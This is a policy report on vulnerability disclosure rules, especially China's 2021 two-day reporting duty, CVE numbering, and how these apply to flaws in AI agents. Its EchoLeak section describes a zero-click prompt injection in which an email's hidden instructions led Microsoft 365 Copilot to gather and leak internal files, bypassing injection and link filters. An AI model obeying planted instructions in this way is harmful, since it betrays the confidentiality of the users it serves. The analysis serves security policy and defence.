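# National vulnerability reporting rules and government access to flaws in AI agents

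## Software flaws, AI agents and who hears of a flaw first

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in a program or its configuration that an attacker can use to read data, alter it or disable a system. An exploit is the code or technique that uses the weakness. A flaw is called a zero-day until the software's maker issues a fix. Until then, anyone who knows of it has a way into the affected machines that their owners cannot close by updating. Governments want to know about such flaws both to protect their own networks and to break into other people's.

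Whether a government learns of a flaw early depends on national rules and habits. Since 2021, China has required makers to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. Japan relies on voluntary reports through a public agency. The European Union requires makers to report flaws that attackers are already using. The United States runs a large public database of flaws and has a separate process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws its own agencies know of or keep them secret. These arrangements were all developed for ordinary software, but they now also have to deal with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model uses tools to do things such as run commands, read mail or browse the web.

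### From discovery to database entry

The finder of a software flaw may be an independent researcher, a security firm, the maker's own staff or, increasingly, an AI model. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and publishes only when a fix is out or an agreed period has passed. The maker reproduces the flaw, works out which versions have it, and writes and releases a fix, usually with a short public notice called an advisory.

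The flaw also needs a name that everyone uses. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the shared international list that gives each published vulnerability an identifier. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, many organisations assign these identifiers, including software makers, open-source projects, researchers, firms that run bounty schemes and national response teams. The organisation closest to the product, often its maker, gets the first chance to assign one. It can reserve an identifier while the flaw is still secret, so an entry may stay empty for months. Once it makes the flaw public, it has 72 hours to publish the record, which must name an affected product, the type of weakness and at least one public source of information. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then copies the record and adds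 detail such as severity scores.

A CVE number identifies a flaw and does little more. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security said that CVE exists to solve a naming problem. The rules recommend assigning a number whether or not a fix is available, so having a number does not mean that a flaw has been fixed.

A government can learn of the flaw in four ways:

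- A law obliges makers or finders to report it. The government then hears soon after they do, often before a fix exists.
- A finder or maker reports it voluntarily, for instance to a national response team that helps to reach the right people.
- An agency's own staff find it, or the agency buys it. The maker may know nothing.
- Officials read the advisory, the CVE record or the NVD, as anyone can.

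The numbering system itself provides a small voluntary channel for reporting flaws. If a maker accepts that an unpublished flaw exists but declines to assign it a number, the finder may turn to an authority of last resort. Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described that work at the July forum, but the difficult cases he discussed were mostly flaws that were already public and had no obvious owner.

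Early access is the time during which a government knows of a flaw and no fix is public. A government can get it through legal reporting duties, voluntary reports, or an agency's own research or purchases. A public database gives a government no lead over anyone else. Under the CVE Program's rules, public information about the flaw must be on the internet before the record appears or at the same moment, and the record may not be the only place where the flaw is first disclosed. Occasionally a flaw becomes public before the software's maker has a fix. A government reading the record then knows of an unfixed flaw, but so do the maker, defenders and rival governments.

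Stockpiling means keeping knowledge of a flaw from the product's maker in order to use the flaw in operations. If the maker reported the flaw, it is presumably working on a fix, so a government can at most use the flaw in the weeks before the fix arrives. A flaw that an agency found or bought can stay usable until somebody else finds it, which may take years. A flaw reported by a finder who has not told the maker could be fixed soon or stay usable for years. Early access alone is weak evidence of stockpiling, because a response team that wants to warn hospitals or power companies needs the same head start as an intelligence service. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reprints an abstract in which the former US cyber official Melissa Hathaway writes of a growing tension between these offensive and defensive interests.

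### What counts as a flaw in an AI agent

The language model is only one part of an agent. In *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks*, Ristig and Hill (2026) list the other parts as control panels, links to messaging services, browser automation, remote-login tools, containers for running code, and access to files. They point out that an agent touches nearly every layer of a system, so one leaked token can quickly let an attacker do everything the agent's operator can do.

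Many flaws in agents are ordinary software faults. In command injection, the program passes text from an attacker to the operating system, which runs it as a command. With broken authentication, the agent takes orders from someone who has not proved who they are. In a sandbox escape, code that should stay inside a closed-off area reaches the rest of the machine. A programmer can find the faulty lines and correct them, and the CVE system handles these flaws as it would handle flaws in a web server or a printer driver. The CVE rules also recommend treating a default setting as a vulnerability if it permits direct exploitation.

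Prompt injection is harder to deal with. An attacker places text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, and the agent follows the attacker's instructions as if they came from its user. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Adir Gruss, a founder of the start-up Aim Security, who blames the design of agents because trusted and untrusted material enter the same "thought process". "Imagine a person that does everything he reads," he said. A maker can filter incoming text, limit the agent's tools or ask the user to confirm risky steps. Each measure blocks some attacks, but none reliably separates instructions from data. Gruss thinks the long-term answer is to redesign models or the applications around them. His company sells protection for agents, which gives him a reason to sound alarmed. But the case below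 supports his diagnosis, since the attack got past a filter that Microsoft had built to stop prompt injection.

Prompt injection sometimes gets a CVE number. The rules advise against treating a way round an "inherently imperfect" detection method as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. On that reading, wording that gets past an injection filter does not get a number by itself, but a route by which the injected text makes the agent send out a user's mailbox does, because the user has lost confidentiality. The classification of such flaws is also unsettled. The standard catalogue of weakness types has an entry for prompt injection, but according to the guidance that CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, reproduces with it, another type may fit better when the hostile text comes from a third party, as it usually does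 with agents.

A model can also behave in unwanted ways without a break-in, such as when it invents facts or when a user talks it into producing text that its maker forbids (a jailbreak). Such behaviour seldom gets a CVE number. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, but it excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy and sends them to separate channels.

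NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the fullest argument for assigning CVEs to the software around a model rather than to the model itself. For any proposed model CVE, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether a CVE number for that particular model would help its users or only restate a weakness that all models share. NVIDIA argues that in almost every case both answers count against assigning a number. It compares the model to a database that answers a malicious query exactly as designed, where the fault lies in the application that let the query through. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned so that a hidden trigger sets off chosen behaviour, because the poisoned file is a distinct item that people can track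 and replace.

The people who run the CVE list tend to agree. A working group on AI presented a draft playbook to the CVE Board (2025) that October, and stressed that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models. The security vendor Zafran objects in *No CVE, No Problem* that the lack of identifiers for AI-specific problems means they take longer to fix after discovery. The objection has some merit. Ristig and Hill note that scanners, dashboards and compliance tools find flaws by CVE number, so an organisation may not know it has a flaw that lacks one. When they wrote, many of the more than 255 advisories for the agent OpenClaw had no CVE number. NVIDIA's argument is still persuasive for jailbreaks, because a number would not identify anything a customer could update, but it does not apply to the backlog in numbering ordinary software flaws.

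### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams that answers questions using a user's mail, documents and chats. Aim Security's researchers spent about three months analyzing it, Goldman reports, and by January 2025 they had a way to make it leak data. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that needed only an email with hidden instructions, and the recipient did not have to click on anything. Copilot read the email while scanning the user's mail in the background, followed the instructions, gathered sensitive material from internal files and concealed where the instructions had come from. Anything Copilot could reach on the user's behalf was at risk. The attack chained several bypasses, including one that evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts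 and one that got round its removal of suspicious links.

Aim reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reports about the company's products. The repair took five months, which Gruss called very long for a flaw of this kind. He said this was partly because the flaw was novel, and it took time to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain the problem to them. Microsoft attempted a fix in April. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a European copy of the CVE record, shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April. In May the company found further problems around the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the finished patch to the same month. Aim withheld its research until the repair was complete.

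Details of the flaw were published over little more than two hours on 11 June. Goldman's article in *Fortune*, which Aim had briefed in advance, is timed at noon UTC. The CVE record followed at 13:22 and the NVD entry at 14:15. The entry from INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has the same date. *CVE-2025-32711 Information* (Brine, 2025) also gives that date for the entry in CNNVD, the Chinese database run by a body under the Ministry of State Security. Brine's is a small third-party site, so the date deserves some caution. Even if it is right, it shows only when the entry became public, not when anyone in China first knew of the flaw.

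The NVD's analysts took another month to analyse the flaw. CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which includes a copy of the change history, dates their first analysis to 10 July. They scored the flaw 7.5 out of 10, while Microsoft had scored it 9.3. Microsoft first classified EchoLeak as command injection, but its record now uses a broader injection category.

For at least four months, Aim and Microsoft knew of a working attack on one of the most widely used AI assistants, and towards the end a journalist knew too. Goldman doesn't mention any government knowing, but an agency could have found the flaw itself or heard of it in confidence. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had affected no customers, and CISA's assessment of 14 June recorded no exploitation. If either company had been required to report the flaw to a government within days of discovery, that government would have had early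 access to it from January.

The repair closed one route into Copilot. In October 2025 Microsoft published another flaw that let an attacker extract information from Copilot in Word (GCVE, *CVE-2025-59252*, 2025), and Intruder lists one that allowed tampering. Both are described only briefly, as command injection, so it is unclear how similar they were to EchoLeak, but they are consistent with Gruss's view that such patches leave the underlying design unchanged.

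### Hosted agents and silent repair

Copilot is a hosted agent, which means it runs on Microsoft's servers and customers reach it over a network, whereas an installed agent runs on the user's own machine. Who has to be told about a flaw depends on whether the agent is hosted or installed.

To repair an installed agent, its maker has to release a new version and persuade people to install it, and attackers learn from the release that something was wrong with the old one. The operator of a hosted agent changes its own servers, and every customer has the repair at once. Customers don't need to act, so the repair doesn't require telling them or listing the flaw in a database. heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* notes that Microsoft's notice on EchoLeak was only for transparency, because users had nothing to do.

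Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledged that cloud providers had generally not disclosed flaws unless customers had to act. A 2019 rule, quoted in Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022), allowed a CVE number for a cloud flaw only if customers or peers had to do something about it. Even those who found a flaw were not always told it had been fixed. A researcher at the security firm Tenable said Microsoft had patched one without notifying Tenable, TechTarget reported. In the 2024 publication, Microsoft promised to assign CVE numbers to critical cloud flaws from then on, whether or not customers had to install anything.

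The current CVE rules point the same way, though with limited force. They forbid numbering authorities to decide whether a flaw gets a number on the type of technology alone, and name cloud services and artificial intelligence as examples. They recommend but do not require that an authority disclose and number a flaw that could do significant harm, even if nobody outside the company has to act. A record that covers only hosted services must carry a tag saying so, and EchoLeak's does. An authority must not assign a number to a flaw that it does not intend to disclose, unless the flaw is already public or someone else is expected to publish it.

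Much therefore depends on the operator's choice, and companies can choose differently. OpenAI generally assigns numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but does not generally reserve them for problems on its servers. Its policy covers only flaws found outside its standard internal security processes. Until a fix is in place, OpenAI keeps a report confidential, sharing it with "relevant partners" at most. It does not say whether these could include a government.

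An outsider who finds a flaw has some leverage over the maker. Once the flaw is public, a maker that refuses to assign it a CVE number, or does not answer within 72 hours, loses its right to be the first to assign one. A supervising body in the CVE Program must then decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if it is, have someone else assign the number. No comparable rule applies when an operator's own engineers find a flaw in a hosted agent and repair it the same afternoon. That flaw may never appear on the public CVE list, and a government that relies on the list would then not learn of it.

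The public record is also less useful to a government that wants to attack hosted agents. Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak for everyone by the time the flaw appeared in the NVD. A published flaw in an installed agent, such as OpenClaw or the coding agent Claude Code, can still be exploited on every machine whose owner has not updated the agent, so a government can use it there even without early access to the flaw.

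## China's 2021 rules: reporting to the ministry within two days

China's two-day reporting duty comes from the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities (RMSV). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which receives the reports, issued the regulations jointly with the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security on 12 July 2021. They took effect on 1 September, according to *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021).

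Until then the government had received only the flaws that people chose to report, as Cary and Del Rosso (2023) explain in *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. It did not receive the flaws that companies found in their own products or heard about from outside researchers. In 2017 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, had tried to keep such knowledge in China by stopping Chinese experts from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where they had been winning large prizes for revealing flaws in widely used products. MIIT published a first draft of the new rules for comment in June 2019, and Stanford's DigiChina project translated it in *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019).

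### Who has to report

The rules apply to makers of network products, network operators, and people and organisations that find, collect or publish flaws. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, by Duan and Xie (2021) of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, lists what each must do.

Makers have the most duties. They must keep a channel open for reports and store the logs for at least six months. A maker that learns of a possible flaw must verify it at once, assess the damage it could do and fix it in good time. It must report the flaw on MIIT's platform within two days. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, the maker must tell that supplier, and if customers need to install an update, it must warn them and help where necessary. The rules encourage makers to reward people who report flaws.

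Under China's Cybersecurity Law, a "network operator" is anyone who owns or manages a network, which includes most companies, according to the law firm Garrigues. Operators must also keep a reporting channel open and immediately verify and repair flaws in their own systems. Lawyers disagree about whether operators must meet the two-day deadline. Duan and Xie do not list it among operators' duties, but Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) do in *Cybersecurity 2026*, and Cary and Del Rosso write that companies must report flaws in products they use as well as in those they make.

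The narrower reading, that the two-day deadline applies only to vendors, has more support. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, which covers the text article by article, places the deadline in Article 7 and applies it to vendors. Operators may still have to report under other law. Yin and colleagues cite Articles 27 and 28 of the Cybersecurity Law, which require an operator that discovers a flaw in a network product or service to tell the competent authorities.

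Commentators disagree even more about whether independent researchers must report flaws. In *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021), the security writer Bruce Schneier took the rules to mean that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. Dark Reading's *China's Claim on Vulnerability Details Could Chill Researchers* (2021) and *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, read them the same way. But Article 6, in the translation that the bug bounty company HackerOne gives in *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, only "encourages" organisations and individuals to report flaws. Duan and Xie also list reports by outsiders as encouraged. Cary and Del Rosso conclude that the rules do not expressly require researchers to report to MIIT, although one of their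 footnotes suggests otherwise.

The text supports the milder reading, but the practical difference is often small, because a researcher who wants a flaw fixed will tell the maker, which then has two days to tell MIIT. The difference matters when the maker is a foreign company that has no business in China and so would have no reason to report to MIIT, or when the researcher would prefer to tell nobody.

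It is also unclear whether the two-day deadline applies to bug bounty platforms, which pass researchers' findings to companies and handle the rewards. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, told The Record that Western platforms might have to give MIIT their Chinese users' reports within two days, even for flaws in non-Chinese companies' products. But according to Duan and Xie's summary, the deadline applies to product makers, while platforms that collect flaws must register with MIIT and guard against leaks. Moussouris's concern would be justified if MIIT applied the deadline to platforms or made passing on reports a condition of registration.

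### What researchers may not publish

The strictest limits on researchers concern publication. A researcher may not publish a flaw before the maker has taken steps to fix it. In urgent cases, the researcher and the maker can assess the matter together and report it to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which then decide whether the flaw can be published early. The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* describes the rule as a general bar on publishing until the authorities have made an assessment. In Duan and Xie's account, the assessment applies only to early publication.

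The rules bar researchers from publishing or supplying programs and tools made specifically for exploiting flaws in ways that endanger network security. Cary and Del Rosso take this to cover proof-of-concept code, which researchers write to show that a flaw is real. Defenders use such code to test whether their systems are exposed, so a ban on it would hinder them too. The wording might allow a harmless demonstration, but a researcher who relied on that would be taking a risk.

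The rules ban deliberately exaggerating the danger of a flaw, and the same provision forbids using a flaw for fraud or extortion. They do not seem to include a standard for measuring exaggeration. Experts often disagree about severity in good faith, as Microsoft and the NVD's analysts did over EchoLeak, so officials have a good deal of discretion in deciding what counts as exaggeration.

Researchers also may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker. This bars a Chinese researcher who cannot get an answer from a foreign maker from asking a foreign response team for help. Read literally, the rule also bars researchers from sending details to a foreign body other than the maker to obtain a CVE number. These effects go beyond blocking the trade in exploits, which Schneier thought was all the rule did, since researchers could still tell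 foreign companies about flaws in their products.

The rules also place three less-noticed limits on publishing flaws. Anyone who publishes a flaw must publish a remedy or precaution with it. During major national events, publishing a flaw requires approval from the Ministry of Public Security. Researchers may not publish details of flaws in networks, systems and equipment that operators are using.

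In Duan and Xie's version, Article 4 forbids anyone to unlawfully collect, sell or publish information about flaws. The word "unlawfully" must belong there, because the rules provide for registered platforms that collect flaws. Schneier and The Record both quote the article without it, which makes the article sound harsher than it is.

A maker that breaks the rules first receives a warning and an order to correct the violation. If it refuses, or if serious harm results, it faces a fine of CNY50,000 to CNY500,000 (about $77,000 at the time), and the manager directly responsible can be fined up to CNY100,000. Researchers and platforms face smaller fines, of up to CNY100,000, but the authorities can also suspend their business, close their websites or revoke their licences. Anyone who uses flaws to endanger network security, or unlawfully sells or publishes them, risks up to 15 days' detention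 and a fine of up to CNY1 million even if the act is not a crime. That penalty also bars the person from key network security posts for five years, and a criminal conviction bars them for life.

Duan and Xie gave these sums in 2021, and the fines may have changed since. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The two-day deadline remained after the amendment, and Yin and colleagues still list it in 2026. The fines in the 2021 rules are trivial for a large company, but the threats to a researcher's career or a small platform's licence are much more serious.

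### Three databases

A report that goes to MIIT enters one of three national databases with confusingly similar names.

| Database | Who runs it | Where its flaws come from | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVDB | MIIT | Makers' compulsory reports and voluntary reports | No flaw records, as of 2023 |
| CNVD | CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre | Voluntary reports, partner databases and reports passed on by MIIT | Flaws, normally after a fix |
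| CNNVD | A body under the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service | Voluntary reports, partner companies and public sources | Flaws that are already public elsewhere |

Even specialists confuse the databases. Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) calls CNNVD the "China National Vulnerability Database", which is the English name of CNVD. The mistake matters because the compulsory reports go only to NVDB, and CNNVD is the only one of the databases that belongs to the intelligence service, the MSS. It would therefore be wrong to say that companies must report flaws to a database run by the MSS.

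The three also have different arrangements with the companies that supply them. CNVD takes reports from a platform at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the commercial marketplace Vulbox, and Butian, which the security firm Qi An Xin runs. CNNVD has its own network of private companies, called technical support units. Cary and Del Rosso found that a company must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, at least five of them critical, to join the top tier. They added up the minimum requirements for all 151 members in 2023 and estimated that the members supply the MSS with 1,955 flaws a year. The figure is based on membership rules because CNNVD does not credit individual flaws to its members.

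The MSS therefore has a supply of flaws that does not depend on the RMSV. The RMSV also encourages outsiders to report flaws to several databases, including CNNVD, which belongs to the China Information Security Assessment Center. Of the 103 companies that Cary and Del Rosso found on membership lists for parts of NVDB, 48 also contributed to CNNVD.

### From MIIT to the MSS

Makers must report flaws in their products to NVDB. SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China, writes that a report must give the product's name, model and version, the technical characteristics of the flaw, the harm it could do and how widely it applies. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Washington think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told The Record that handing over all the technical details was the most troubling part of the rules. SESEC does not list a working exploit among the required contents,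 but a good description of the flaw would save an attacker much of the work of finding it.

MIIT's Cybersecurity Management Bureau runs the platform, and four technical institutes help oversee it. One of them, the China Software Testing Center, lists the MSS among its customers, though that alone does not show that it passes on reports. Cary and Del Rosso found five databases behind the main platform: for general network products, industrial control systems, Chinese-made technology for government use, connected vehicles and mobile apps. Outsiders rarely see the entries, because access requires Chinese nationality and a Chinese telephone number. Even if they did, they could not easily follow a flaw from one system to another, because MIIT's identifiers do not match CVE, CNVD or CNNVD numbers.

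MIIT must then share the report with the Ministry of Public Security's notification centre and with CNCERT/CC. SESEC says MIIT does this at the same time as it receives the report, while Cary and Del Rosso say only that it happens later. The police can use the information to warn organisations. Cary and Del Rosso think the police could also use it for surveillance, since the Ministry of Public Security hacks targets inside China.

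CNCERT/CC runs CNVD, which under its charter distributes information on flaws to "technology collaboration organizations". These organizations are supposed to build the information into the security services they offer customers. Cary and Del Rosso found that the organizations include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, the bureau that oversees CNNVD. They also include Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the US insurer Anthem, and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies attack and defence.

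Chinese documents support every link in this route. The RMSV requires MIIT to share reports with CNCERT/CC, the charter provides for distribution to partners, and the membership lists include the MSS office. Cary and Del Rosso did not trace an actual report along the whole route, and the documents do not show how much detail reaches the Beijing office or how soon. CNCERT/CC may remove technical details or hold some reports back until a fix is out. There is strong evidence that the MSS has a way to receive flaws reported to MIIT, but much weaker evidence of how often it gets usable ones that way.

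The public databases offer some indirect evidence about what happens to the reports. CNVD's section for industrial control systems published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suggest that CNVD may have been waiting for makers to issue fixes, or that MIIT may not have been passing researchers' findings on to makers, who would then have issued fewer fixes. At least one foreign company told them that it submitted its own flaws to MIIT's industrial database but received no reports of flaws that others had found in its products, and that it was hearing of fewer flaws from China than before. This fits the second explanation, but one company's experience doesn't establish it. Researchers worried about the new rules might instead have stopped looking for flaws in foreign products, or stopped reporting them.

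### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The best-known case under the rules arose within three months. Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a flaw in Log4j that could let an attacker take control of a machine remotely. Log4j is a free tool that programmers build into Java software to keep logs. It runs on many servers and devices and is maintained by the Apache Software Foundation, a US non-profit. Chen told Apache by email on 24 November 2021, and the flaw became public on 9 December.

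MIIT's platform received its first report of the flaw that same day, from a different organisation. The state-run Global Times' *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch* stresses that this was 15 days after Alibaba Cloud had detected the problem. The system had given the Chinese government no head start over the rest of the world on one of the most serious flaws ever found.

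Later in December, MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from its partnership for sharing threat information. The ministry made no public statement, and Alibaba did not comment. ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability* and the South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug* both relied on the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, wrote that the new law "encourages" companies to notify the government first. Article 6 encourages outsiders to report flaws, but Duan and Xie's summary of the rules includes nothing about telling the government before the maker.

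Alibaba did not make Log4j, and its email to Apache was the one kind of foreign report that the rules expressly allow. If Alibaba was only an outside finder, MIIT punished it for not making a voluntary report. But a cloud company's own products may well contain Log4j, and a maker whose product has a flawed component must report the flaw to MIIT within two days as well as telling the component's supplier. It is unclear from press reports which view MIIT took. The suspension was not among the penalties that Duan and Xie list, which suggests that MIIT was treating Alibaba as a partner that had failed to meet its commitments, not as a company that had broken a rule.

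The sanction was formally mild but potentially expensive. Membership is official recognition that a company is good at spotting and handling threats, and the *South China Morning Post* wrote that losing it could hurt Alibaba's cloud business, though the size of the effect was hard to estimate. Other Chinese companies had good reason to conclude that MIIT expected them to report any serious flaw they found, no matter who made the product. This single case from 2021 gives little idea of how often MIIT enforces the deadline against ordinary product makers.

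### The case for the rules as defence

The stated purpose of the rules is to get flaws fixed and protect users, and China had reason to want this. The Strategist, published by an Australian think tank, argues that foreign commentary has largely overlooked this aim. It cites a 2015 survey by the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, which found flaws in 43.9% of more than two million websites. Owners fixed only 4.7% of them after being notified. Chinese authorities also reported large numbers of foreign attacks, including almost 4,000 by a single group. Many companies had ignored known flaws before the RMSV made fixing them a legal duty.

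Several of the rules follow good practice in coordinated disclosure. MIIT can also put pressure on makers that are slow to fix flaws, and the team behind its mobile app database helps companies with repairs. Before a flaw is fixed, security firms that received early reports could write rules to detect attacks that use it. Cary and Del Rosso consider this an advantage over the American system, though they could not confirm that Chinese firms have access to all the reports.

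They otherwise doubt the defensive value of early access. They cite an average of nine days between report and fix, which the security firm Mandiant measured in 2018–2019, and argue that a government can do little to protect private networks in that time. The average is a weak guide to AI agents, since Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak. Longer repairs make early access more valuable for both defence and attack. Determining whether China uses reported flaws in attacks requires other evidence, including the record of its hacking groups.

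A central store of unfixed flaws also endangers its owner, even if the government holding it wants to use it only for defense. Moussouris told The Record that her biggest worry was that other countries would copy the two-day rule and each build a collection that adversaries could steal. A foreign spy who got into NVDB would find recent flaws in Chinese products, many presumably still unfixed, along with the names and versions of the affected products.

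### How far the rules reach AI agents

The RMSV covers hardware and software products in general, which includes agents. If a Chinese company makes an agent and finds that a stranger can use it to run commands on a customer's computer, the company has to tell MIIT within two days. The same would probably apply to a serious prompt injection flaw. The Strategist quotes a definition that includes weaknesses in software, hardware and "organizational processes", which is broad enough to cover a way of making an agent act against its user. It's less clear when the two days would begin for such a flaw. A company might hear every week of new wording that fools its agent through the same weakness, and could reasonably say that it had already reported the flaw.

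The rules cover foreign makers that do business in China. Cary and Del Rosso found a few foreign companies among those submitting flaws in their own products to MIIT's industrial database, so at least some comply. The Strategist points out that this creates a conflict, because a flaw in a product sold worldwide also affects customers in countries whose governments may not know of it yet. A foreign maker with no staff, customers or partners in China has little reason to file a report, and MIIT has no obvious way to force it to. A Chinese researcher may tell such a company about a flaw without involving MIIT, as Chen did with Apache.

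The rules are hard to apply to open-source agents because a loose group of volunteers around the world may have no company that could count as the maker. They apply more easily to companies that build on such a project. If a free agent has a flaw and a Chinese cloud provider packages it for customers, the cloud provider counts as a product provider and would have to report the flaw to MIIT and notify the project. MIIT could therefore learn of an unpublished flaw in a foreign open-source agent even though the project's own developers had no duty to report it. This becomes more likely as more Chinese companies package the agent.

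The disagreement about network operators matters for hosted agents. Under Duan and Xie's reading, a company that only runs an agent on its own servers has to repair a flaw but need not report it to NVDB within two days, while Yin and colleagues' reading requires both. According to The Strategist, even the term for product makers probably includes developers of web applications and websites, which would bring in most hosted agents, so a cautious company would report. The ban on publishing details of flaws in systems that operators are using also particularly affects hosted agents, because all of them are running systems. A Chinese researcher who found a flaw like EchoLeak in a domestic assistant could tell the operator, but might never be free to publish the details.

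None of the five databases that Cary and Del Rosso found behind MIIT's platform in 2023 was specifically for AI. A flaw in an agent would have gone into the database for general network products, or the one for mobile apps if the agent ran on a phone. MIIT may have added an AI database since. The MSS side has a "national AI security vulnerability database", and the organisers of a conference on vulnerability analysis announced its first technical support units on 22 September 2026. Sina's *启明星辰入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库首批技术支撑单位* (2026) carries a notice from Venustech, a security company on the list. Sina Finance's *360首批入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库优秀技术支撑单位* (2026) reports that CNNVD also chose Qihoo 360, for finding, giving early warning of and submitting AI flaws. CNNVD is thus extending its network of company suppliers to AI. These companies' submissions would add to anything the MSS receives through the RMSV.

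MIIT has been tightening its links with the platforms that collect flaws. On 10 November 2026, NVDB and 18 of these platforms, including Butian and Vulbox, signed an 18-article pact, according to Yicai's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026). It covers registration, user management, and the handling of flaws from collection to publication. Although the platforms call the pact self-discipline, NVDB organised its drafting.

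AI companies are also starting to find flaws in large numbers. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai keeps a public disclosure ledger, *披露账本*, that lists 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Only 53 of the flaws are public. These include flaws in the Linux kernel, FreeBSD and Apple's Safari browser, and most of the recent entries have both a CNNVD and a CVE number. As with EchoLeak, the CNNVD entries do not show when the MSS first knew of the flaws. As a finder, Z.ai appears to have no duty to report the 2,383 unpublished flaws to MIIT, but the rules encourage it to, and Alibaba's suspension gives it a reason to.

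## Does China use the reported flaws for attacks?

No one has publicly traced a flaw from a report under the RMSV to an attack. Chinese documents show how the MSS could receive the flaws that makers report to MIIT, and security companies regularly catch Chinese hacking groups using zero-days. Researchers have looked for a link between the reports and the attacks in publication dates, counts of attacks, leaked chats and the timing of a large hacking campaign. In 2022 the congressional commission USCC stated as fact that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. But much of the evidence for a link is older than the RMSV or concerns flaws that reached the state by other routes.

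### Late entries in CNNVD

The oldest statistical evidence comes from CNNVD, the MSS's database. In *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, Moriuchi and Ladd (2017) measured how long CNNVD and the American NVD each took to list 17,940 flaws that became public between September 2015 and September 2017. They counted from the first mention of each flaw anywhere on the web, according to a companion study by their employer, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future. CNNVD was usually much quicker, averaging 13 days against 33 for the NVD.

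Moriuchi and Ladd then examined the exceptions, 268 flaws (about 1.5% of the total) that the NVD had listed within six days but CNNVD had taken more than 28 days to list. High-severity flaws made up 43% of this group, compared with about a third of all flaws, and the authors put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at 0.016%. They concluded that the MSS was probably checking serious flaws for use in operations before CNNVD listed them.

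The 43% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group contains only flaws that the NVD listed quickly. The NVD gives priority to serious flaws, so the group would have contained unusually many of them even if CNNVD had treated all flaws alike. Two other findings are stronger evidence. Across the whole data set, CNNVD took about three days longer to list high-severity flaws than the rest, although its entries for them contained no extra detail. When a company published a batch of flaws on one day, CNNVD sometimes split the batch by severity. For example, it listed the minor flaws in a Cisco batch from April 2017 after 42 days and the more serious ones after 148 days.

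Moriuchi and Ladd also looked at 32 flaws that malware linked to Chinese hacking groups had exploited. The NVD had listed 31 of them first, although CNNVD normally came first 43% of the time. But CNNVD had listed 30 of the 32 within six days. The NVD came first because it had listed almost all of them within one day, as one would expect with obviously important flaws. The pattern was similar in Moriuchi and Ladd's comparison group of 13 flaws exploited by tools linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA), of which the NVD had listed 11 first. With samples this small, a difference at least as large as the one between the two groups would occur by chance about one time in five.

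Two delays received most of the attention. CNNVD took 57 days to list a Microsoft Office flaw (CVE-2017-0199). During that time, a suspected Chinese group was using the flaw against analysts at Russian and Central Asian financial firms. Those analysts were unlikely to rely on a Chinese database, so the delay would have done little to help that operation. CNNVD took 236 days to list backdoors in phone software from the Chinese company Shanghai Adups Technology. The software sent users' text messages and call logs to a server in China. Most of the affected phones were in China, where businesses do follow CNNVD, so a delay could have helped domestic surveillance. It could also have spared the company embarrassment.

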